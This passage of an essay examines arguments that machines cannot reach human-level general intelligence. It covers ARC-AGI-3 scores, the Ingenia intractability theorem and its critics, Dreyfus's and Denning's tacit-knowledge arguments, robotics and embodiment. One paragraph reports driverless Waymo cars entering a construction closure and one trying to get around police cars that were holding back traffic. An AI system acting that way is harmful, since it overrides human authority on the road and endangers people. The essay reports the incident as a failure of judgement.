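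A sceptic's best reply is that the format became public in March, so companies could train later models on similar games. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, an article in The Decoder, reports some evidence for this from Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Practice with the genre may therefore explain part of the rise. But many of the human players had presumably played video games before too, and the particular games in the test were still new to the models.

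Teams outside large companies now get good results too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 percent, using an open-source system that runs offline.

Landgrebe and Smith's prediction was already wrong, at least on ARC-AGI-3, when they published it on 9 October 2026, five weeks after GPT-6 Astra's result. They wrote that it was already obvious that machines fail on new material, and cited *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues.

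Their one remaining good defence is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The games are logic systems, and ARC Prize itself says that they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. So the scores refute the claim that machines can't handle what was absent from their training, but leave open whether machines can handle a world that keeps changing.

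### Adequate responses without preparation

Landgrebe and Smith have a better answer to the definition objection than most deniers. They point out that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. In the book they distinguish the ability to adapt to new situations, which they think all animals have, from the ability to reason, plan and understand complex ideas, which they think only humans have. Both definitions describe what a system can do and neither mentions neurons or feelings, so observers can check whether a machine has intelligence in this functional sense.

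The difficulty is in the words "without any preparation". A person who deals calmly with a burst pipe for the first time has had decades of experience with water, tools and other people. If that experience counts as preparation, people don't respond without preparation either. If it doesn't, a language model's general training shouldn't count as preparation for a game it has never seen. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra has shown some intelligence in Landgrebe and Smith's own sense, though only in a small and orderly world.

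Researchers could test the rest of Landgrebe and Smith's claim by designing games whose rules and goals drift during play in ways no earlier game has prepared players for. People would find such games hard too, but Landgrebe and Smith would have to predict that people will always adapt better than any machine.

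## Whether human-like ability can be learned from data

An old objection is that a machine can only give back what people have put into it. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, reads this as an objection to computers in general, since the Engine could in principle have computed anything that a Turing machine can.

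Turing answered Lovelace in 1950. He said that machines often surprised him, mostly because he hadn't worked out what his own instructions implied, so she was wrong if she meant that they never surprise us. He also questioned whether anyone can be sure that their original work didn't come from something they were taught. His most important answer was that machines could learn. People could write a program resembling a child's mind, which would be simpler than one resembling an adult's, and educate it with rewards and punishments. Turing expected the teacher to have little idea of what was going on inside the machine.

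AI developers now work in roughly this way. Nobody can write out the rules for telling a fox from a dog in a photograph, but engineers can write a program that adjusts millions of numbers until its answers about labelled photographs improve, and the result can tell the two animals apart. The engineers ordered the adjusting, as Lovelace's defenders could point out, but they didn't work out the rules themselves, just as a school that orders its pupils to study doesn't make their later discoveries.

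### Recombining what people wrote

The modern version of Lovelace's objection is that a trained system can only recombine its data. In 2021 Emily Bender and three co-authors expressed this idea by calling language models "stochastic parrots" that haphazardly stitch pieces of language together. Guerzhoy interprets the phrase as comparing language models to an older kind of program, the n-gram model. An n-gram model counts which words have followed each sequence of n − 1 words and continues a text with one of the common ones.

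N-gram models are limited. One that works digit by digit with n = 5 predicts each digit from only the previous four, so it can't add two ten-digit numbers, because the digits it needs come earlier. Raising n soon becomes unworkable, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10^23 five-word sequences, and people have written only a tiny fraction of them.

A language model doesn't store a table of sequences, though, so it need not share these limits. Whether recombining is a limit depends on the size of the pieces. Language models do more than recombine whole phrases, as their handling of invented languages and their new proofs show. Perhaps they only recombine single words and steps of reasoning, but so does a mathematician whose proof uses only familiar axioms and rules.

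A more serious question is whether a machine could learn human abilities from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of objections to language models depend on this question. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that the models lack an internal model of the world, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that they can't reason about the effects of intervening in it. Neither argument shows that a neural network couldn't represent such knowledge, so the dispute is about whether the network would learn it through training.

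### Dr. Ingenia's problem

The strongest formal claim that learning will fail comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program behaves as people do, but they question whether anyone could find it.

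They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in far better conditions than any real one. Ingenia can collect any number of examples of situations and what people did in them, without errors or irrelevant details. Any method of machine learning is available at no cost, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that with a reasonable probability satisfies

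Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits. A larger n allows more complex situations.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s.
- Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] is the probability that the program does something a person might do.
- |B_s|/|B| is the probability of getting this right by picking a behaviour at random.
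- ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat chance. It may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show any of 10 of them. A random choice is then right 1 percent of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², Ingenia's program has to be right 1.01 percent of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low on purpose. They reason that if even this is intractable, real engineers with messy data and higher ambitions must face a problem at least as hard.

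### How the proof works

The proof borrows a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives examples that each pair a string of n bits with a single bit, 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of at most a given length k always predicts the single bit correctly.
2. No program of that length predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss.

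In the second case, the best possible program is right with probability at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. If δ is one half and n is 10,000, the advantage over a coin toss is at most 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30.

In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling perfection from guesswork is NP-hard, although it looks easy. A fast method for it would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method, though nobody has proved it.

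Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Give the method its examples, treating each long string as a situation and each single bit as a behaviour.
3. The method produces a program. Test the program on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
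5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise no program this short could do so. If it doesn't, answer that no such program exists.
6. This would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is NP-hard. So Ingenia has no fast method.

They call this result the Ingenia theorem and conclude that AI systems produced in the next few decades will be "decoys", which may look human-like in casual tests but will fail careful ones. The theorem doesn't imply that AGI is logically impossible, and they describe Ingenia's task as possible in principle but provably infeasible. It also wouldn't rule out every route to AGI, since Ingenia works only from examples of behaviour, while someone who copied a brain would have far more information.

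The word "infeasible" also needs care, because NP-hardness alone doesn't show that a problem takes exponential time. A method's running time can grow faster than any fixed power of n without growing exponentially. So the theorem doesn't by itself establish the astronomical amount of computation that van Rooij and colleagues describe.

### Human behaviour or any behaviour

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out a more basic flaw in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the examples as records of human behaviour, but in the proof the examples can come from any source that an efficient program could imitate. Ingenia's method only has to work on records of human behaviour, yet the second step of the argument gives it examples from any such source.

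Nobody can learn every possible code from examples, since a person who could would be able to break every modern cipher. It would be the same mistake to conclude from this that nobody can learn Portuguese by listening to people speak it. Learning Portuguese doesn't require the ability to learn every code, because Portuguese is full of regularities that a good cipher is designed not to have.

Human behaviour is full of regularities. Guerzhoy mentions that a record of human chess moves would have to follow the rules of chess, and that photographs of natural scenes have a layered structure. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no fast method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s.

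To show that the proof was flawed, Guerzhoy replaced "human behaviour" in it with other things to be learned. The proof uses no facts about people, so if it showed that human behaviour is intractable to learn, the same would be true of learning from examples which images have an average brightness below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner that measures average brightness will find that cut-off quickly. The proof would also apply to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to label in 2012.

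A hard general problem can have easy cases. The standard example is SAT, which asks whether a list of conditions about true-or-false statements can all hold at once. SAT is NP-hard. But if each condition mentions only two statements, as in "A or B", the problem becomes easy. Take these four conditions:

- A or B
- not A, or C
- not B, or C
- not C, or D

If A is true, the second condition makes C true and the fourth then makes D true, so all four conditions hold. If a choice leads to a contradiction, one tries the opposite choice, and a computer can handle huge lists like this in a moment. So one has to show not only that SAT is hard but that the particular list is hard, and van Rooij and colleagues haven't done this for human behaviour. According to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, AI has already brought most of the benefits people would expect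 if every NP problem were easy, without breaking codes.

Guerzhoy's criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij's group has continued to present the theorem as proof that machine learning can't scale up to human cognition. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij considers it important that the theorem is restricted to sources that an efficient program could imitate. That restriction excludes very little, because it still allows behaviour generated by a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to turn any text into something that looks random, and nobody has shown that people behave like that.

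### Could part of human behaviour be unlearnable?

A defender could say that people sometimes behave like a cipher. Anyone with a pencil and enough patience can encrypt a message, so a complete record of human behaviour would include examples that no machine could learn to predict.

Guerzhoy replies that this depends on what the record contains. If people write down their working or publish the procedure as a computer program, a machine can learn from the steps as well as the results. The encrypted messages are unpredictable only if the record leaves out the secret key. A clever person who saw only those messages would do no better, so a machine's failure to predict them hardly shows a lack of intelligence.

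Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, identify a better-founded limit on training data. They prove, under a common assumption in complexity theory, that any fast way of generating training examples with correct answers for an NP-hard problem draws them from an easier version of the problem. A model may therefore score well on the examples without being able to solve the hard cases. They found this effect in a problem about database queries, where common ways of generating data made models look more accurate than they were.

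This is a good reason to distrust some high scores. But human teachers also have to produce their exercises and answers in a reasonable time, so their pupils face the same limit.

### Why learning works at all

Any learner has to generalize beyond its examples, and the examples alone never determine how. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization to others that fit the examples equally well. Legg and Hutter's preference for simple patterns is an inductive bias, and so is a child's tendency to assume that a new word refers to a whole animal, not just its ear.

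The no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning show that no bias is best for every possible problem. Suppose a panel has eight buttons. Six of them turn on a light, and nobody has tried the other two. One learner might predict that both will turn on the light, while another predicts that neither will.

| What the last two buttons do | Hopeful learner's correct predictions | Contrary learner's correct predictions |
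|---|---|---|
| Both turn on the light | 2 | 0 |
| Only the first does | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second does | 1 | 1 |
| Neither does | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If all four possibilities are equally likely, both learners do only as well as someone who tosses a coin. The same is true for any learner and any number of buttons. Experience helps only because possibilities in the real world aren't all equally likely. Whoever built the panel probably had a reason to connect six buttons to the light, and that reason may apply to the other buttons.

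Engineers improve learning by choosing a bias that suits the problem. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 numbers, and an artificial neuron connected to all of them has a weight to learn for each. A convolutional network instead applies the same 27 weights to every small patch of the image, perhaps three pixels by three. This builds in the assumption that an edge or an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. The assumption would be useless for scrambled images, but it suits photographs, and it helped the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet.

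These theorems apply to brains too. A child learning to speak hears only a limited number of sentences, and infinitely many grammars fit them. If Ingenia's problem were intractable for every learner on actual human behaviour, it would be intractable for children, yet they learn to behave like the adults around them. Evolution has surely given children a head start in the form of an inductive bias, but a defender of the theorem who cites this would need to show that engineers could never build a suitable bias into a machine.

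Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, reports that van Rooij said in a talk that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A good inductive bias consists of such assumptions. Guerzhoy accepts that the right ones for AGI may never be found, but says nobody has proved that they won't be.

In 2023, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that a child acquires a language quickly from "minuscule data", whereas ChatGPT is a lumbering engine for matching patterns. A child does hear far fewer words, something like 100 million by the age of twelve, while companies train their largest models on trillions. This gap suggests that children are much better predisposed to learn language than today's networks are, but it is evidence only against present methods.

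Neural networks also learn some languages better than others. Chomsky and his co-authors claimed that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training GPT-2 models on altered forms of English. Some forms had shuffled words, and others had grammar rules that depended on counting a fixed number of words. The models learned these languages less well than ordinary English.

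Van Rooij's group agrees that computational limits apply to people. In *How hard is cognitive science?* (2021), Patricia Rich, with de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij, analysed the problem of working out from someone's behaviour what cognitive processes produced it. Van Rooij and colleagues cite this work to argue that scientists can't go faster than they do. More recently, van Rooij and Guest have warned that it is a fallacy to think cognitive science can be automated, according to Radboud University. They may be right that careless automation would produce bad science. But if people can make slow progress on a problem that is intractable in general, its intractability can't stop machines from doing the same.

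Guerzhoy also argues against the view that no efficient process could produce a system with human-level language. The Earth, he says, is a physical system that has already produced creatures with such language, so either the supposedly hard problem is easy or something exponentially unlikely happened here. One could still reply that it was luck, as one could to Chalmers's evolutionary argument, but it would have to be enormous luck. The argument doesn't directly refute the Ingenia theorem, which is about learning from records of behaviour, because evolution had no such records to learn from.

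### Nothing to prove a theorem about

People who raise the definition objection usually want a task they can test. Here they need a definition for a stricter reason, because a theorem about human-like behaviour has to specify mathematically which behaviour is human-like. Van Rooij and colleagues don't specify this. They define the form of the examples precisely, as strings of bits, but rely on the reader to understand what makes the examples human. Guerzhoy argues that without a definition, nobody can prove that a known hard problem reduces to this one.

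The standard that Van Rooij and colleagues do define is so low that a useless program could meet it. Suppose a program replies to every remark with "Sorry, could you say that again?" People say this in many situations, whereas they almost never say a random string of letters. If behaviours are typed replies, this one-line program beats chance by far more than the theorem requires, and real language models beat chance by even more. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail even this low standard, but for conversation this is plainly false.

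They could set a higher standard, such as giving replies that an expert couldn't tell from a person's after a week of questioning. That might be much harder to learn, but they would need a separate proof, because we can't infer how hard the demanding version of a problem is from the fact that its minimum version is easy.

People who think AGI is possible can't prove it either. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. He expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone can prove that it is human-level. Engineers can build a system and see what it does without first defining human-level ability, but a proof that every such attempt will fail needs that definition.

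Someone who denies that machines can match human intelligence could pick one well-defined part of human behaviour, such as translating between two languages or diagnosing fevers, and try to prove that no fast method can learn it from examples. Such a proof would be hard to give because people learn to do these things. Human learners also fail at the tasks that computer scientists have good reason to think unlearnable, such as predicting the output of a cipher with a secret key.

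## Bodies, tacit skill and judgement

Records of human behaviour may leave out much of what people know. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words, and several critics of AI think no machine can acquire it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous in the 1950s and 1960s. *Can Machines Be in Language?*, a column in Communications of the ACM, quotes his summary: "We know more than we can tell."

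One of Polanyi's examples was riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and the bicycle then follows a curve that keeps it from falling further. For a steady turn,

1/r = g × tan θ / v²

where r is the radius of the curve, g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ is the angle of lean and v is the speed. At 5 metres per second, a lean of 5 degrees calls for a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the radius has to be about 7 metres. Polanyi gave a version of this rule in 1958 and pointed out that cyclists don't know it. A beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

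### The assumption that Dreyfus attacked

In the early 1960s, students at MIT told the young philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that computers had made the theories of knowledge he taught obsolete, as Brey (2001) recounts. He answered with *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, and later with an enlarged edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He thought AI researchers were relying on four assumptions:

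1. The brain works with something like on-off switches.
2. The mind applies formal rules to bits of information.
3. People could write down everything they know as formal rules and facts.
4. The world consists of separate facts that mean the same in any context.

Dreyfus argued that not all knowledge can be written down as rules. He started from the fact that somebody has to apply a rule. If applying each rule took another rule, there would be no end to the rules needed, so at some point a person must simply see what to do.

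He also argued that no list of facts settles which facts matter. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, its past races and its jockey. But the horse may be allergic to a plant that grows near the track, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A program could store these possibilities, but there are endlessly many others, and it could never check them all.

People rarely have this problem, and Dreyfus thought this was because they have bodies, needs and a life to lead. A thirsty person who walks into a kitchen notices the tap and the glasses without first ruling out the number of floor tiles as irrelevant. He and his brother Stuart also described skill as developing through five levels, from beginner to expert. A beginner at driving changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an expert does it by feel and no longer uses the rule.

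The part of this argument about rules does not apply to systems that learn from examples, because nobody has to write the rules down for them. In a 2021 column for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described how AI moved from tasks that people can explain to tasks for which they have only tacit knowledge. Dreyfus wrote in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* that neural networks supported his account of skill, though they still had a long way to go.

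Dreyfus's remaining objection was that a network might not generalise as people do. He told a story, possibly a legend, about an army that trained a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well, but somebody then realised that the pictures with tanks had been taken on a day with different weather, and the network had only learned to recognise the weather. Dreyfus thought a network would need human needs, emotions and a humanlike body to pick out the similarities that matter to people.

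Dreyfus's claim is about inductive bias, and it was reasonable in 1992. But a body isn't the only source of evidence about what matters to people, because they also write about it constantly. Although a language model has never been thirsty, it can tell a thirsty guest to look for a glass and ignore the tiles. It can also explain why the jockey's quarrel might affect the race. Dreyfus may still be right about cases that people seldom write about.

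### Denning and the representation problem

The computer scientist Peter Denning, best known for his work on computer memory, thinks that learning from data doesn't solve the problem. Denning, in *Turing's Mistake*, blames Turing for the belief that human intelligence can exist without a body, and therefore in software. His publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, quotes the book at length and lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he says machine learning can't capture:

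- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and with our surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills, such as playing the violin
- social and historical culture

What Denning calls the representation problem can be put as a short argument:

1. A machine can compute only with data and instructions that someone has encoded in a physical form it recognises.
2. Nobody can encode tacit knowledge in such a form.
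3. So no machine can have tacit knowledge.

Denning's evidence includes Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense for computers. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, and Denning says they still didn't give expert systems enough common sense to be experts. He also mentions the violinist who plays beautifully but can't tell a pupil how to do it.

To "encode" knowledge can mean to state it in sentences or to record it as data. Cyc's staff had to state what they knew, and Denning is right that they couldn't put much of it into words. A microphone, however, encodes a violinist's playing as thousands of numbers a second without anyone having to describe it. The Communications of the ACM column, which makes much the same case as Denning, says that skill "can only be demonstrated but not decomposed to bits". But a camera can turn a demonstration into bits,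 and a program can look for patterns in them.

People also learn skills that nobody can explain to them. The violinist's pupils listen, copy, practise and accept corrections, and some become virtuosos. Since pupils can learn a skill their teacher can't describe, the lack of a description can't be what stops a machine from learning it.

Machines can also learn a skill by practice alone. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a program learn to balance a simulated bicycle. They gave it no rule for steering, and its only feedback on balance was a penalty for falling over. A simulated bicycle is much simpler than a real one in traffic, but the program learned to balance without being able to state the rule for doing so, as Polanyi said of human riders.

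Denning expects neural networks to form a "machine tacit knowledge" that people can't understand, and writes that machines cannot read our tacit knowledge "and we cannot read theirs". So he accepts that a computer can hold, as numbers, knowledge that nobody can put into words. He therefore needs to explain why human tacit knowledge could never take that form. But he admits that how people hold it "is largely a mystery", and that nobody knows what to measure in the body to reveal it. This limit of known methods doesn't show that machines can't learn such knowledge.

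Some philosophers define tacit knowledge in a way that lets us look for it inside a machine. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) uses a definition by the philosopher Martin Davies. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of something if one internal state, which we can describe as carrying that knowledge, causes all the behaviour that depends on it. Suppose one state in a language model leads it both to name Paris as France's capital and to send a traveller there to see the French parliament. This would count as tacit knowledge, while two separately memorised answers would not. Davies denied that neural networks could meet his definition, but Budding argues that language models can.

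The sociologist Harry Collins argues that the barrier is social. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), he argued in 1990 that expert systems can't hold knowledge that exists in social practice, and in 2018 that deep learning doesn't acquire social understanding either. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of physicists who decided to ignore a fringe paper about gravitational waves. They relied mostly on a sense of the field that they had developed through conversations within a small, closed group. A language model that reads only published papers misses those conversations.

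Any physicist outside the group also lacks this knowledge. Collins acquired much of it by spending years among gravitational-wave researchers, though he never did their work. In 2006 he and a physicist answered the same questions about the field, and nine researchers read both sets of answers. Seven couldn't tell which were the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. His success suggests that a machine would need access to the researchers' conversations as a participant. If Collins thinks a machine that took part would still fail to learn, he has to explain what it would miss.

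### Driverless cars and robot hands

Driving is a good test of these views because it takes bodily skill, the ability to notice what matters and some understanding of other people. Lowney (2026) reports in *The Rise of the Machine* that Dreyfus claimed computers could never drive cars, since driving depends on skills that nobody can state as explicit instructions. Lowney reports that Collins also expected computers never to drive.

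By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo found that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The cars have sensors and brakes and learn from a great deal of recorded driving, but they have no hunger, fear or childhood, so driving on ordinary city streets doesn't require a living body.

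The cars' failures fit Dreyfus's account better. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways because several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Almost any human driver would understand that a row of police cars across the road means "stop", even without having seen one before. An average injury rate is a poor measure of how the cars handle situations this rare. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, and its staff can advise a car remotely when it fails to interpret a situation.

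Robot hands have progressed more slowly than driverless cars. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in their training data. In November 2025 it described a three-stage method for improving such robots. A person demonstrates the task by remote control, then corrects the robot's mistakes, and finally the robot practises by itself. One robot trained this way made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and others folded unfamiliar laundry and assembled cardboard boxes.

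This is very close to how the Communications of the ACM column says people acquire a skill, through practice with the help of coaches. However, the company trained its robots for only a handful of tasks, and people had to judge each attempt and set up the next one. The robots don't come close to the range of a good plumber, who works in cramped spaces on pipes that somebody else installed badly. But the training is still strong evidence against the claim that nobody can communicate performance skills to machines.

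### New uses for old things

Some biologists argue that machines will always lack the flexibility to see what an object could be used for. They call the actions an object makes possible for a particular creature its affordances. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a rodent can hide behind and an insect can land on.

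Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue as follows:

1. Nobody can list in advance all the uses an object might have.
2. An algorithm can deal only with possibilities that someone has defined in advance.
3. So no algorithm can find and exploit truly new uses.
4. Organisms do this, and general intelligence requires it.
5. So AGI is impossible within the current, algorithmic approach to AI.

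Stuart Kauffman tells a story, said to be true, about engineers trying to invent the tractor. The engine was so heavy that it broke every frame they put it on. Eventually somebody noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the frame.

The argument's weak step is its claim about what algorithms can deal with. A chess program has no list of all possible games, but the rules and a search method let it reach positions nobody has seen. A short program could print every English sentence of up to 50 words, including "Use the engine block as the frame." Almost all of those sentences would be nonsense or bad advice, so the hard part is picking out the ideas that work. To do that, a machine can use information about materials, run simulations and try ideas out.

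Machines have already found uses that their makers didn't list. *Self-organized control for musculoskeletal robots* (2016) describes a robot arm whose controller discovered that it could shake a half-full bottle and swing a pendulum in a circle. This is a modest example, because the arm didn't use the shaking for anything. In 2019 OpenAI trained simulated characters to play hide-and-seek, and the seekers surprised the programmers by learning to ride on top of boxes to get over walls. The rules of the simulation already allowed this, but the same objection would apply to the engine block, since the laws of physics already allowed it to hold up a tractor.

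Jaeger (2023) also argues, in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, that living things, unlike algorithms, can set their own goals because they make and maintain themselves. This difference may be important, but it doesn't explain why a machine couldn't find a new means to a goal that someone else had set. Kauffman's engineers didn't need to invent their goal either, since they already knew they wanted a tractor.

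### New explanations

The computer scientist Erik Larson makes a similar argument about explanations in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He relies on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of inference. Deduction draws out what the premises already imply, and induction extends a pattern from observed cases to others. Abduction is a guess at an explanation:

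1. Something surprising is true: the kitchen floor is wet.
2. If a pipe had burst, a wet floor would be no surprise.
3. So there is some reason to suspect that a pipe has burst.

A floor could be wet because the dog knocked over its bowl or because somebody dropped some ice. Larson thinks general intelligence depends on picking out the few explanations worth considering. He argues that neither deduction nor induction can do this, and that nobody knows how to program it.

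Not knowing how to program something doesn't prove that no program can do it. A machine may also learn to guess well, as people do, even if its designers have no theory of guessing. In 2025 Google tested an AI system on the puzzle of how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. The system's top suggestion was that the DNA attaches to the tails of various viruses. A team at Imperial College London had already found this in experiments but had not yet published it. The system had important clues from the team's earlier papers, but scientists usually start with clues too.

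Larson mainly argued against the belief that human-level AI is inevitable. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of his book in The New Atlantis, says it exposes the limits of "today's statistics-based 'deep learning.'" On that reading, the book describes a limit of known methods, and one can accept most of it without thinking that AGI is impossible.

### Calculation and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished "reckoning" from judgement. Reckoning is the calculation that computers do, however powerful. Judgement, in his sense, also requires a commitment to the world itself. Someone with judgement knows that a map can be wrong about the land, cares whether it is, and takes responsibility for acting well. Smith argued that neither deep learning nor any other proposal available at the time would lead to judgement.

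The Communications of the ACM column agrees that machines can't care or make commitments, citing as evidence that people blame the designers when a language model causes harm. That is true, but it shows that the designers are responsible, not that the model is incompetent. Parents may likewise have to pay for a window their child breaks, however good the child is at arithmetic.

Cantwell Smith's account is more useful if we ask how judgement shows in behaviour. A nurse with good judgement who sees an impossible temperature on a chart suspects the thermometer and takes the reading again. She also changes her mind when the patient gets worse, and admits her mistake. We can check whether a machine does these things. A machine that did them reliably would have the benefits of judgement even if it cared about nothing. If it failed, a critic would still need to show that better training or design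 could not help. The car that tried to get around the police showed poor judgement, but it is evidence about only one system in one year.

### Does it have to be a living body?

Many of these arguments, including Dreyfus's, apply only to machines without bodies, so they don't apply to robots. If a robot also needs something at stake, engineers can give it a battery that runs down, parts that break and a reason to protect both. It could also spend years among people. Dreyfus might say that the robot's needs would still be too unlike ours, but that would only show that the engineering is difficult.

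Denning requires more, because he thinks a robot without a biological body can't grasp how a musician feels. This repeats the argument from experience, and it limits what the robot can do only if listeners could hear the difference. Roli and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the current algorithmic approach to AI, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of artificial system. Nobody in this group has shown that an artefact couldn't have whatever a body contributes, even if engineers had to grow part of the artefact from cells.

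### The alien on the radio

Critics who stress bodies and practical skill define intelligence more broadly than Turing and his followers do. Some roboticists at Brown University think language models are not truly intelligent and that Turing was wrong to treat disembodied language as a sufficient test (Brown University, 2026). Including physical action in the definition of intelligence answers the definition objection well, because it gives machines specific tasks to perform. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, for example, suggested asking a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Landgrebe and Smith's emphasis on practical coping also leads to tests like this.

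The definitions are less helpful when they include care or feeling but don't say how a machine without them would fail. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, avoids this problem. He defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information, whatever the system is made of. He lists 23 conditions that he thinks any such system must meet, including a connection between its symbols and the world. He also makes five predictions and names the kind of test that would refute each one. But he concludes only that neither scaling alone nor any single advance in design will produce AGI.

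An alien who talks to us only by radio is a hard case for anyone who thinks intelligence needs a body, and Chen and his co-authors used it to argue against that view. Suppose the alien explains new physics, gets our jokes and gives sound advice about a marriage, and then mentions that it has never had a body. It would be strange to reply that it isn't intelligent after all. One could say that it falls short of human-level intelligence because it can't tie a shoelace, but that only adds physical skill to the list of required abilities, without showing that the other abilities depend on a body.

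A better reason for caring about bodies, suggested by Will Conner in the discussion at Daily Nous, is that general intelligence may require feedback from one's surroundings. The alien gets some feedback, since it can ask questions and find out whether its advice worked. It is unclear how much more it would need. Lenat, who built Cyc, pointed to Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, could not use her hands, and had learned about the world mainly from books read to her, yet she was intelligent and well informed. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings and a body that others could move around in the world. That is true, but it is a much weaker requirement than having the skilled hands and eyes that his examples usually involve.

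In *Embedded or embodied?*, Collins (1996) accepted many of Dreyfus's arguments but found essential faults in them. Unlike Dreyfus, he came to think that belonging to a society matters more than having a particular body. If he is right, the alien could learn a great deal about us just by talking to enough people for long enough.

Dreyfus could still predict that the alien will fail at some conversations. It might not be able to talk a nervous beginner through a first bicycle ride, or help someone find the right tap to turn off in a flooded kitchen, because it has never balanced or gripped anything. This is a fair prediction, and people can test it today by asking a language model for such help by voice alone.
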